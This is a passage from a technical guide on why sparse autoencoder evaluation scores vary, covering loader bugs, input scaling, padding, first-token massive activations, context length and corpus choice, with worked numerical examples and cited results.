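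Sometimes the library implements the model incorrectly. TransformerLens's developers list a missing embedding scale in Gemma, a wrong normalisation constant and a missing soft cap among the recurring causes. In the comments of *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, code for loading a GPT-2 variant into TransformerLens sets the small constant in layer normalisation by hand because the library overwrites it. Such errors generally change the predictions, so the evaluator can detect them from the intact model's loss or logits.

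To find the source of such an error, TransformerLens's developers compare the two implementations layer by layer and look for the first difference. They start with a single token, which is enough to trigger most of these bugs, and turn off weight processing so that its effects can't be mistaken for a bug. If the difference appears only when processing is on, they turn on its options one at a time.

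### The decoder bias

Once the activations are right, the evaluator has to make sure that the SAE computes the same function as it did in training. The evaluator first checks whether the code should subtract the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding. Bloom suspected he had got this wrong with Marks's SAEs in 2024.

Suppose an SAE has a single latent that reads the first entry of the activation, with $b_{\text{dec}} = 3$ and $b_{\text{enc}} = -0.5$. The decoder multiplies the latent by 1 and adds 3. The table shows the results for two activations when the code subtracts the decoder bias once (as intended), not at all, or twice.

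| Subtraction | Latent at 3.2 | Reconstruction of 3.2 | Latent at 5 | Reconstruction of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once (correct) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Left out | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Twice | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the code omits the step that subtracts the decoder bias from the input, a latent can be active on a token where it should be inactive, and the reconstruction counts the bias twice. The decoder bias is usually near the mean activation, so this error tends to activate latents that point along the mean on almost every token, which raises L0, the L1 norm and the reconstruction error. Subtracting the bias twice has the opposite effect on these latents and lowers L0. Latents that point away from the mean respond in the opposite direction to each error, so the net effect varies between SAEs.

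Double subtraction is a particular risk with Gemma Scope, whose released weights already include the subtraction. A loader that follows the training recipe repeats it. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, an L0 far from the published value is a sign of this error. A TopK SAE has a fixed L0, so the evaluator has to compare the explained variance instead.

The most direct test is to run the new loader on a few activations and compare its latents and reconstructions with those from the original training code. This test also catches errors in scaling and thresholds, and it doesn't require running the language model.

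### Input scaling

The size of activations varies by several orders of magnitude between layers and hook points, according to Lieberum and colleagues, so many researchers rescale them before training. Safety CLI's copy of the SAELens changelog lists three settings: no scaling, a single factor based on the average length of the activations, and a separate factor for each vector that brings them all to the same length. The target length is sometimes 1 and sometimes $\sqrt{d}$. For Gemma 2 2B, $\sqrt{d}$ is 48, so confusing the two makes the SAE's input about 48 times too large or too small.

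An error in the input's scale can change which latents are active, because the biases and thresholds don't scale with the input. Suppose an SAE has no encoder bias, every threshold is 0.5, and four latents have correct encoder outputs of 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 and −0.5, so two are active. If the input is three times too large, the outputs are 6.0, 3.3, 0.9 and −1.5, and three latents are active. If the input is three times too small, only the first latent is active.

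Lieberum and colleagues provide indirect evidence that input scale affects L0. They tested their base model SAEs on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. When they rescaled the chat model's activations to the average size of the base model's, L0 fell for individual SAEs, but the trade-off between L0 and explained variance worsened only very slightly. An evaluator can multiply the input by different factors, divide the output by the same factor each time, and see which factor reproduces the published L0. Explained variance is a weaker guide, because a slightly oversized input activates more latents and may even improve the reconstruction.

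A single scaling factor can be absorbed into the weights. If training used $x = x_{\text{raw}}/C$, Lieberum and colleagues get an equivalent SAE for raw activations by setting

$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,b_{\text{enc}} - C\,W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ holds the JumpReLU thresholds. The matrices stay the same. The first equation also absorbs the subtraction of the decoder bias. Every latent becomes $C$ times larger, so the L1 norm changes by that factor, but L0, explained variance and spliced loss do not change. This works only when $C$ is the same for every token. An SAE that brings each vector to the same length must keep doing so at evaluation, and then undo it for each reconstruction.

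Forgetting any one of these terms breaks the equivalence, and SAELens had such a bug. Version 4.0.10 has a fix described as "normalize decoder bias in fold_norm_scaling_factor", which suggests that earlier versions absorbed the factor without rescaling the decoder bias. The changelog gives no effect sizes, but a rough calculation suggests the error could be large. With $C = 50$, the decoder bias would be 2% of its proper size. At layer 4 of Pythia-70M, Heimersheim's figures imply that the squared length of the mean activation is 43% of the variance. If the decoder bias equals that mean and the encoder doesn't use it, losing 98% of it adds about 41 percentage points to the FVU.

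The explained variance formula based on residual variance would miss this error completely, as it does any constant offset. A direct test is to check that the SAE gives the same raw reconstructions before and after absorbing the factor. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) records that version 6.13.0 added a test of this step for all the library's architectures.

The factor can also get lost between training and evaluation. According to Safety CLI, a later SAELens update saves the estimated factor with each training checkpoint and deletes it once it is folded into the weights. Without the saved value, an evaluator has to estimate the factor again, perhaps on different text. If the value remains after folding, the next program may apply it a second time.

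### Thresholds, TopK and batches

A loader must also reproduce the rule that decides which latents are active. If it drops a JumpReLU SAE's thresholds and applies a plain ReLU, many weak latents that should be zero become active, and L0 rises sharply.

BatchTopK SAEs usually select active latents differently in training and at evaluation. In training, they keep the largest encoder outputs across the batch, with an average of $k$ per token. Suppose $k=2$ and a batch has two tokens. Token A has outputs of 5, 4, 3 and 1, and token B has 2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The four largest are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so A gets three active latents and B gets one. If A is instead batched with a token whose outputs are 9, 8, 7 and 6, A gets none, and its reconstruction is only the decoder bias.

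At evaluation, a fixed threshold avoids this dependence on the rest of the batch. With a threshold of 1.5, A always has three active latents. The training code usually estimates the threshold from the smallest outputs that were kept in its batches, so L0 should be near $k$ on similar text but can differ on other text. Two groups that use different rules will therefore get different L0 values, explained variances and losses. An L0 of exactly $k$ on every corpus suggests that the code is still selecting latents by batch or by token. To check, the evaluator can score the same tokens in a different order and with a different batch size, since each token keeps the same latents under a fixed threshold.

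Some libraries rescale each decoder direction to length 1 and multiply the corresponding encoder weights and bias by the original length. This leaves the output of a ReLU SAE unchanged, but it can change which latents an ordinary TopK SAE selects. Suppose $k=1$ and two latents have encoder outputs of 3 and 2, with decoder directions of length 1 and 2. Before rescaling, the SAE selects the first latent. After rescaling, the encoder outputs are 3 and 4, so it selects the second. L0 is 1 in both cases, and only the reconstruction and loss differ.

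SAELens 6.12.3 includes a fix to "properly convert old SAELens TopK SAEs on load", but the description of the fix doesn't explain what had gone wrong or how much it affected scores. Any such SAE scored with an earlier 6.x version is worth scoring again.

SAELens can also add an SAE's reconstruction error back to its output, which is useful in experiments that alter individual latents. The changelog lists a fix to this option in version 4.0.7. Leaving the option on during an evaluation makes the output equal to the original activation, so the explained variance is 100% and the loss increase is zero, apart from rounding. Until version 6.14.2, in October 2025, the evaluation function also behaved differently by default when called from Python than when run from the command line.

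### Numerical precision

Researchers often run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, to save memory. It stores two to three significant digits, so a single rounding changes a value by at most 0.4%. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs in 32-bit precision and then evaluated them with both the SAE and the language model in bfloat16. They found a negligible effect on the curves of loss increase against L0. Precision is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in scores, at least for SAEs like these.

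Individual latents are less stable than the averages. A JumpReLU latent with an encoder output just above its threshold can drop to zero after rounding, and a TopK SAE can swap two latents whose outputs are nearly equal. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, amplify small errors in the same way. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the absolute error of the logits for one such model, Mixtral, in half precision. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many SAE latents switch on or off between number formats.

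A more serious problem can arise when the evaluation code keeps its running totals in bfloat16. Between 256 and 512, the format can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. If every batch has an error of 1, the total stops growing at 256, and after 1,000 batches the code reports an average error of about 0.26 instead of 1. The symptom is an average that keeps falling as the sample grows. Converting each batch's result to 32 bits before adding it fixes the problem.

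An evaluator needs to know how much rounding error to expect before deciding whether a small discrepancy is rounding or a bug. TransformerLens's developers compared their bridge with Hugging Face and typically found maximum differences below 0.00005 in 32-bit precision and below 0.01 in bfloat16. A faster attention routine that many models use by default raises the 32-bit figure to 0.0005, so they recommend the plain routine for comparisons. If doubt remains, they run both versions in 64-bit precision, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a difference caused by a bug about as large as before.

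## Padding, special tokens and context length

Two evaluators who read the right activations and load the SAE correctly can still disagree about which token positions to count. A sequence may contain padding, special tokens and a first token whose activations are unlike all the others, and including any of these can change an average by more than the difference between a good SAE and a poor one. Sequence length determines how common those tokens are and how far into a text the SAE has to reconstruct activations.

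### Turning documents into sequences

A language model processes a batch of text as a rectangular grid with one sequence per row, so every row must be the same length. Since documents vary in length, an evaluator has to pad the short ones or pack several into each row.

Padding adds filler tokens after the text (right padding) or before it (left padding). An attention mask, a grid of ones and zeros, makes the attention layers ignore the filler. GPT-2 and similar models attend only to the current and earlier positions, so right padding cannot affect the activations of real tokens, even without a mask. Unmasked left padding can, because it comes before the text. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector to each token based on its position. If 88 filler tokens precede a 40-token text, the text gets the vectors for positions 88 to 127 instead of 0 to 39, unless the code renumbers the positions.

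Even with an attention mask, the model computes an activation and a prediction at every padding position, so the evaluator has to exclude these positions from the averages separately. Excluding them by token ID is risky because GPT-2 has no padding token. Code usually pads with the end-of-text token, which also separates documents and often serves as the BOS token, so removing every copy also removes some real positions.

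Packing joins documents end to end with a separator between them and cuts the result into full-length sequences. This needs no padding, but most sequences then start in the middle of a document, and tokens after a separator can attend to the unrelated document before it unless a mask prevents this. The evaluator also has to decide whether to prepend a BOS token to every sequence, which some tokenisers do by default.

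### Averages that include padding

Filler is easy to predict after other filler. Suppose that half of 128 positions are padding with a loss of 0.1 and the rest have a loss of 4.3. An average over all positions gives

$$\frac{64 \times 0.1 + 64 \times 4.3}{128} = 2.2.$$

Including padding in the average loss makes both the model and the SAE look far better than they are. Suppose half the positions are padding, with a loss of 0.1, and the model's loss on real tokens is 4.3, for an average of 2.2. If splicing in the SAE's reconstruction raises the loss on real tokens to 4.6 and leaves the padding loss unchanged, the average rises to 2.35, an increase of 0.15 instead of 0.3. If zero ablation gives a loss of 10 at every position, including padding raises loss recovered from 94.7% to 98.1%.

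Including padding can raise or lower explained variance. Padding activations tend to form a tight cluster away from the real tokens. Suppose the real tokens have a variance of 100 and a mean squared error of 20, which gives an explained variance of 80%. Suppose also that half of all positions are padding, with identical activations at a squared distance of 400 from the real tokens' mean. The variance over all positions is then $0.5 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 400 = 150$. If the SAE has learned the padding vector and reconstructs it with a squared error of 2, the mean error is 11 and explained variance rises to 92.7%. If the SAE was not trained on padding and its squared error there is 400, the mean error is 210 and explained variance falls to −40%.

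Padding affects L0 just as unpredictably. Suppose half the tokens are padding and an SAE has 60 active latents on real tokens. The average L0 is 35 if 10 latents are active on padding, and 130 if 200 are. The L0 of a TopK SAE usually won't change.

The amount of padding depends on the texts and the length limit. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tokenised 128 WikiText entries for GPT-2 and got 9,811 tokens after cutting each entry at 128. Had they padded every entry to 128 tokens, padding would have filled 40% of the positions. With a limit of 512, the same entries contain 12,831 tokens, and padding each to the limit would have filled 80% of the positions. Their scores are unaffected because they excluded padding, but someone who forgot to exclude it could easily mistake the effect of the extra padding for an effect of context length.

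Code often pads texts only to the length of the longest one in each batch, so a padding error usually makes the score depend on how texts are grouped. To check for this, an evaluator can score the same texts one at a time and then in large batches. The results should be identical apart from rounding.

### Very large activations at the first token

In the middle layers of many language models, the first token's activation vector is far longer than those of other tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) traces this to a few entries of the vector. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry is about 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. The large values occur in the same two entries whatever the text. They appear abruptly after an early layer, stay almost constant through the middle of the network, and shrink in the last few layers.

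The affected tokens depend on the model. In GPT-2, Sun and colleagues found these values only at the starting token. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first period or newline, and Mistral-7B has them at the starting token, at delimiters and at some words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of".

The first token's position matters much more than its identity. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary produce the large values when they come first. A first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which pushes almost any token in the same direction. Periods and newlines can attend so strongly to themselves that they are transformed in much the same way. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the last step to a single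 entry of one MLP's input vector. Once that entry passes a threshold, the MLP's output contains the large values.

The language model depends on these values. Later tokens attend mostly to the tokens that carry them, a pattern known as an attention sink. When Sun and colleagues set four such values in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37% and the model could no longer predict text. Setting them to their average over 100 sequences had almost no effect. The first token's activation is therefore close to a constant that the model needs. An SAE can easily learn this constant if its training data include the first token, but may badly damage the model's output if they don't.

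A low relative reconstruction error may not be enough to preserve a model's predictions. Gao and colleagues found that the residual stream of GPT-2 small has a norm more than ten times larger at the first position than elsewhere, except in the early layers and the final one. Their SAEs had an unusually low normalised error at the first position, yet replacing the activation with its reconstruction harmed the prediction there more than at other positions. They suggest that attention at later tokens uses the large component. The prediction at the first position would then depend on a much smaller part of the vector, and an error that is small relative to the whole vector can be larger than that part.

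### One outlier among 128 tokens

Suppose the first token has a squared distance of 1,000,000 from the mean, and the other 127 tokens each have a squared distance of 100 and a squared error of 20. The table uses the ratio of totals and holds the mean fixed.

| Tokens counted | Total squared error | Total squared distance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 ordinary tokens | 2,540 | 12,700 | 80% |
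| All 128, first token's error 1,000 | 3,540 | 1,012,700 | 99.65% |
| All 128, first token's error 900,000 | 902,540 | 1,012,700 | 10.9% |

The SAE reconstructs the ordinary tokens equally well in all three rows. The second row describes an SAE that has learned the first token, and the third row describes one that has not. In practice the outlier also pulls the mean towards itself, but recomputing the mean still gives 99.65% in the second row.

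The per-token average is less sensitive because the outlier counts as one token in 128. With the mean fixed, it is 80.2% in the second row and 79.5% in the third. The shifted mean still affects it by adding about 61 to the squared distance of a typical ordinary token, which reduces that token's relative error and raises the second-row score to about 88%.

A single outlier can also distort L0. If a ReLU SAE has 50 active latents on each ordinary token and 5,000 on an unfamiliar first token, the average over 128 tokens is 89.

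Delisle and Tan trained two sets of SAEs on real models, one on all tokens and the other without activations whose norms were more than ten times the median. They scored each set with and without those outliers and averaged the results over three training seeds.

| Model | Training tokens | Explained variance, all tokens | Explained variance, no outliers | Spliced loss, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
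| GPT-2 | All | 99.6% | 90.6% | 4.11 |
| GPT-2 | No outliers | −253% | 90.7% | 5.32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | All | 99.1% | 87.1% | 3.20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | No outliers | 92.0% | 87.2% | 3.50 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All | 95.6% | 82.6% | 3.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | No outliers | −544% | 82.8% | 3.77 |

For each model, the two SAEs get nearly the same scores on ordinary tokens. On all tokens, their scores differ by 353 percentage points for GPT-2 and 639 for Gemma-2-2B because of the choice of training data. Someone who downloaded the second GPT-2 SAE and scored it on all tokens would conclude that it was broken.

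When measuring spliced loss, an evaluator can exclude a token from the average but still replace its activation with the SAE's reconstruction. If the first token's reconstruction is bad, every later token attends to the damaged vector, even if the first position doesn't count towards the loss. Evaluators should therefore keep the original BOS activation if the SAE never trained on that token. Lieberum and colleagues write that they mask special tokens when they aggregate their results, but it is unclear from this description whether they replaced the BOS activation with the SAE's output.

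Conversely, good overall explained variance can hide a failure on activations with large norms. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard SAE with one whose encoder responds to an activation's direction rather than its norm. The two have about the same overall explained variance, but the standard SAE's is negative on the quarter of activations with the largest norms. This is possible because the error for that quarter is divided by the variance within it, which is much smaller than the overall variance.

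### Dropping the first position

Excluding the first token sometimes solves the problem. Delisle and Tan measured the share of activation variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. With sequences of up to 128 tokens, dropping the first position reduced this share from 96.7% to 3.9% for GPT-2. The share fell only from 92.4% to 88.2% for Pythia-160M and from 99.9% to 99.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B, so other positions in those two models must also carry outliers.

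The result can also depend on whether the input includes a BOS token. With one, dropping the first position reduced the figure for Llama-3.1-8B from 96.6% to 2.9%. Without one, it fell only from 98.2% to 91.3%, likely because other tokens, perhaps delimiters, take over the BOS token's role. Dropping the first position therefore can't make up for omitting the BOS token. By contrast, the figure for Gemma-2-2B was 76.5% with a BOS token and only 8.8% without one.

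Another of Delisle and Tan's results for Gemma-2-2B shows why it matters how code defines the first position. With a 512-token limit, dropping position 0 of every row left the share at 70.8%, while also dropping special tokens reduced it to 11.8%. Left padding would explain this, because position 0 would then contain filler and the BOS token would come later in the row. This is only a guess, since Delisle and Tan describe right padding in their general setup. Still, code that drops position 0 from a left-padded batch will usually fail to remove the BOS token.

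A mask based on special tokens does not remove the outlier when sequences start with ordinary text, as they do with GPT-2's default tokeniser, because the outlier is then a normal word.

### Which tokens the major releases exclude

The table combines the releases' own descriptions with Delisle and Tan's account of their conventions.

| Release or benchmark | Tokens excluded |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, base models | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding, in both training and scoring |
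| Gemma Scope, chat model | The fixed prefix before the user's message, in training |
| Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope | Start, end and padding tokens |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | None by position, but every vector has length 1 |
| Qwen Scope | Activations of extreme length, in training |
| SAEBench | BOS, end-of-sequence and padding, in scoring |

Lieberum and colleagues leave out the chat prefix because its tokens are the same in every document and their activation vectors have much larger norms than those of other tokens.

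OpenAI scales every vector to length 1, which keeps the first token but reduces its weight. Gao and colleagues consider this reduction one of the main effects of the scaling. Because of the scaling, the published errors apply only to the scaled vectors. Delisle and Tan compared the total FVU of one of these SAEs with its FVU after removing the first principal component. Removing the component multiplied the FVU by 1.03 on scaled vectors and by 10.9 on the original ones, where the long first tokens dominate the total.

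Qwen Scope is the hardest release to score consistently because its developers removed activations with large norms but don't give the cutoff they used. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on SAEs for Qwen3-8B-Base. The table shows explained variance for SAEs with $k=50$.

| Layer | All tokens | Cutoff 5× | Cutoff 10× | Cutoff 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
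| 18 | 77.5% | 67.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 30 | 92.6% | 71.6% | 71.7% | 92.6% |

The cutoffs removed about 0.8% of the activations, or roughly one per 128-token sequence, except at layer 30, where the 20× cutoff removed none. Removing these activations raised the score by 78 points at layer 7 and lowered it by 10 at layer 18. At layer 30, two evaluators who both exclude extreme activations could report 72% and 93% because they chose different cutoffs.

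### Why long sequences can break an SAE

GPT-2 adds one of 1,024 learned position vectors to each token's embedding before the first block. Training an SAE on 128-token sequences covers only the first 128 of these vectors. At position 600, the residual stream contains a position vector for which the SAE may have no suitable latents, so the reconstruction may omit it or substitute directions that belong to earlier positions. Later attention layers use position to find particular tokens, such as the previous one, so these errors also degrade their outputs.

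Some SAE latents track position. Gao and colleagues examined the most frequently active latents in various SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 64-token sequences, and found that the top two were always the same. One was active on about 40% of tokens and responded more strongly later in the sequence. The other was active on about 35% and responded more strongly earlier, except at the first position. Training did not constrain how these latents behave beyond 64 positions, for example at position 600.

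Later tokens are also harder to reconstruct for reasons unrelated to position vectors. Gao and colleagues found that error rises with position even within their short sequences, and suggest that the residual stream contains more features when there is more text to draw on. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the error by position for SAEs at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. It rises quickly from near zero over the first few tokens at all three hook points, then develops differently:

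- For attention outputs, it keeps rising but is almost flat after 100 tokens.
- For the residual stream, it also keeps rising and levels off more gradually.
- For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.

They suggest that attention matters most when there is a lot of earlier text to use, while MLPs do more local processing, such as recognising short phrases. The increase in the language model's loss seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens, but it was too noisy for them to measure the effect of position reliably.

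Residual stream error will usually be lower when averaged over 128 positions than over 1,024, even if the SAE works at every position. A failure outside the training range should appear as a sharp rise near the training length. To detect it, the evaluator has to plot how far the spliced loss exceeds the intact model's loss at each position. The spliced loss alone is misleading because the intact model's loss tends to fall as it gets more context.

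### GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M

After the failed replication, Marks made a plot of this kind for his own layer 1 SAE on Pythia-70M. Unlike Bloom's GPT-2 small SAEs, Marks's SAE did not deteriorate beyond 128 tokens, although he had also trained on sequences no longer than that. The plots for the two models have different vertical scales, and the Pythia plot covers only one SAE, so they are better evidence of a difference between the models than of its size.

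Marks's first explanation was GPT-2's position vectors. Pythia instead uses rotary embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys inside each attention layer so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. Rotary embeddings add nothing to the residual stream, so an SAE for Pythia receives no new position vector at position 129. A commenter found the result unsurprising because better performance on long text was a main motivation for rotary embeddings.

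His other explanation was that he had trained on sequences of varying length, with left padding up to 128 tokens, while Bloom had used a fixed length. This seems much weaker, because varying the length below 128 never gives the SAE a token with more than 127 tokens before it. If anything, it gives the SAE more short contexts and makes its training data less like long text. Mixed lengths could still have helped indirectly, for example by weakening the link between position and content.

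Marks's results for two layers of GPT-2 small fit the position explanation. On long OpenWebText sequences, the SAE raised the loss by about 3.1 at layer 1 and 1.1 at layer 7. Position vectors are added before the first block and probably make up a larger share of the residual stream at layer 1, so failing to reconstruct them should raise the loss more there. But two layers are weak evidence, and an error at layer 1 also passes through more blocks, which could explain the larger increase.

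Another comment in the thread blamed the combination of learned position vectors and short training sequences, and predicted that changing either would be enough. Bloom planned to train on longer sequences. Marks's explanations could be separated by training SAEs on GPT-2 and Pythia, each with fixed and varying lengths, and scoring all four on long text, but nobody seems to have published this experiment. If position vectors are responsible, only the two GPT-2 SAEs should fail.

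Another test for GPT-2 takes less compute because it requires no training. The evaluator numbers the positions of a 100-token text from 500 to 599 and compares the loss increase with the increase under ordinary numbering. A much larger increase with the shifted numbering would suggest that the position vectors are responsible, since the amount of context is the same.

### The same SAE at three context lengths

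Delisle and Tan ran the closest later experiment, testing a published SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They scored about 100,000 activations at each of three sequence lengths. The last column gives explained variance after removing the first principal component from both the activations and the errors.

| Sequence length | Variance in first component | Explained variance | Explained variance without it |
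|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 97.6% | 80.6% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 93.7% | 81.1% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 88.1% | 82.2% |

Explained variance falls by almost 10 points at the longer lengths, and the unexplained fraction becomes five times as large, because outliers are rarer. A sample of 128-token sequences contains 16 times as many first tokens as an equally large sample of 2,049-token sequences, and the SAE reconstructs the huge vectors at these tokens almost perfectly. It reconstructs the rest of the activation slightly better at the longer lengths, so the drop does not show that the SAE deteriorates on long text.

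The absence of a real decline fits the rotary explanation, but this isn't a clean test. Delisle and Tan don't give the length of the sequences the SAE was trained on, and if these were long, the absence of a decline would need no explanation. They also packed documents together to form the longest sequences, but not those in the other two sets. The packed sample includes only 22 separator tokens, but removing them raises the FVU from 11.9% to 12.2%.

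Rarer outliers might also account for part of the remaining gap between Marks's and Bloom's explained variance scores. Marks used longer sequences, so his sample would have contained fewer first tokens, which could have lowered his score even if the SAE worked equally well at every position. The effect should be larger at layer 7 than at layer 1, where GPT-2's first token is probably still close to normal size. This is consistent with the remaining gap, which is about 7 points at layer 7 and 3 at layer 1. The size of the effect would also depend on which explained variance formula each used and whether Bloom's SAEs had learned to reconstruct the first token well.

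## Training and evaluation corpora

SAE scores depend on what the text is about, even when two evaluators count the same positions in sequences of the same length. The training corpus affects the SAE's weights because an SAE learns latents for what its training text contains. The evaluation corpus determines which activations the SAE reconstructs and how easily the language model can predict the text.

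Separating these two effects takes two SAEs and two corpora. The explained variances in this table are invented:

| SAE | Scored on web text | Scored on code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on web text | 85% | 78% |
| Trained on code | 76% | 88% |

All scores in a column use the same evaluation text, so any difference between them comes from training. Training on code raises the score on code by 10 points. Each row shows a single SAE, and its scores differ because the evaluation text changes. The 7-point drop in the first row therefore doesn't show how much the lack of code in training lowers the score, since code may be easier or harder for any SAE to reconstruct. If two papers each train and test on their own corpus, readers can only compare 85% with 88%, which mixes the effects of the training and evaluation corpora.

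### How the evaluation corpus enters the formulas

Explained variance depends on the corpus because the corpus affects both the SAE's reconstruction error and the variance of the activations. A squared error of 20 gives an explained variance of 80% if the activations have a variance of 100, but 90% if they have a variance of 200. The same SAE can therefore score 10 percentage points higher on a corpus with more varied activations, even if its reconstructions are no more accurate.

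Mixing different kinds of text adds variance of its own. Suppose that part $c$ of a corpus contains a share $w_c$ of the tokens, with mean squared error $E_c$, mean activation $\mu_c$ and variance $V_c$ around that mean. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{\sum_c w_c E_c}{\sum_c w_c V_c + \sum_c w_c \lVert \mu_c - \mu\rVert^2}.$$

The last term measures how far apart the parts' means are. If two equally large parts each have an error of 20 and a variance of 100, the SAE explains 80% of the variance on each. If the squared distance between their means is 200, the mixture has a variance of 150 and the SAE explains 86.7% of it. A score on a varied corpus such as The Pile can therefore be higher than the score on any of its parts.

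Spliced loss depends on how predictable the text is. If the intact model has a loss of 2.0 on code and 3.3 on web text, and the SAE raises these to 2.4 and 3.5, the spliced loss is lower on code even though the SAE raised the loss twice as much there. Reporting the increase in loss removes this dependence. Loss recovered reintroduces some of it, because zero-ablating the residual stream gives a similarly high loss on most text, so the gap between the ablated and intact losses is wider on predictable text. With an ablated loss of 10, an increase of 0.4 scores 95.0% on the code and 94.0% on the web text.

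### The same SAE on different text

Lieberum and colleagues evaluated the Gemma Scope SAEs on several validation subsets of The Pile, a corpus the SAEs were not trained on. The loss rose least on DeepMind's mathematics dataset and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suggest that the mathematics is easy because it is formulaic, and that Europarl is hard because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text.

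Both explanations are plausible, but the loss increase isn't enough to confirm either. The model might also predict the right token in formulaic text even from a badly distorted activation. The FVU on each subset would help distinguish these explanations, because SAEs that lack latents for other languages should leave more variance unexplained on Europarl as well as raising the loss.

Many papers train SAEs on one corpus and score them on another. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes fixing the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions at 1. The paper trains SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B on 50 million tokens of The Pile and scores them on OpenWebText, using the ratio of totals for explained variance and zero ablation for loss recovered. It reports better reconstruction than standard training across both models, three SAE widths and four sparsity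 levels.

Training on The Pile and evaluating on OpenWebText is fair in this comparison because the change of corpus applies to both methods. It may even be the better test, since a method that only fitted peculiarities of The Pile would lose some of its advantage on OpenWebText. But the absolute scores are harder to interpret because some of the unexplained variance may come from the change of corpus, as it did in Marks's first run on GPT-2 small. Measuring that share would require scoring the same SAEs on held-out text from The Pile.

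### Base models, chat models and chat text

Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on conversations. Researchers often test whether an SAE "transfers" from one to the other, but some tests change the language model, some change the text, and some change both.

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) first varied only the model. They used The Pile to train one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, then swapped them. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the base model's SAE gave nearly the same spliced loss as the chat model's own SAE, though with a higher L0. Results were similar for Qwen1.5 0.5B. The swap failed for the first Gemma 2B model, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual.

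These results exclude activations with extreme norms, which make up less than 1% of the total, because the swapped SAEs reconstructed them so badly that the errors spread to later tokens. Fine-tuning the base Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations removed the need for this filter. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and had a lower L0.

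Kissane and colleagues then tested the SAEs on about 50 instructions and Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to them, substituting reconstructions in either the answers only or the prompts only. Both SAEs' reconstructions were worse on this text than on The Pile, but the difference between the two SAEs stayed small. In this very small sample, changing the text affected reconstruction more than changing the model did.

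The way the model generates its answers also affects the loss. Kissane and colleagues always took the most likely next token, which makes the intact model's loss on its own answers artificially low. Lieberum and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,024 answers from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, but sampled each token according to the model's probabilities. Text sampled this way follows the model's own distribution, so the expected loss increase equals the KL divergence.

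In that test, the base model's SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model, but the gap on FVU was larger. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. An evaluator could therefore conclude that the base model's SAEs transfer well or only moderately, depending on the metric. Neither set of SAEs was trained on real conversations, since even the chat model's SAEs were trained on ordinary pretraining documents wrapped in chat formatting.

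A small difference in loss between two models can also obscure a high loss on both. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that Gemma Scope SAEs raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.863 for the base version of Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 for the chat version, and concludes that the SAEs transfer. The difference between the versions is small, but an increase of 0.86 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by more than half, so something may have gone wrong in both evaluations.

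Researchers often change both the model and the text between training an SAE and applying it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trains an SAE on the GPT-4o base model with pretraining documents, then applies it to chat conversations in fine-tuned versions of the model.

### Concepts that the training text lacks

An SAE can have good average scores on chat text and still miss a concept that matters in chat. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on The Pile and one on chat data, by how well they reconstruct the refusal direction. This is a direction in activation space associated with the model declining a request. The SAE trained on The Pile could not reconstruct it in a sparse, interpretable way. The SAE trained on chat data did better and also had more useful latents for steering refusals. Both SAEs used the same language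 model, so the training text explains the difference.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma Scope SAEs on a dataset of chat conversations. The original and fine-tuned SAEs had similar spliced loss and loss recovered, but the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98 with fine-tuning.

The paper calls this slightly higher fidelity, which I think understates the improvement. Even after the best possible rescaling, a reconstruction with cosine similarity $c$ misses a fraction $1-c^2$ of the direction's squared length. This fraction is 26% for the original SAEs and 4% for the fine-tuned ones. The loss hardly changes because a single direction has little effect on predictions for most tokens.

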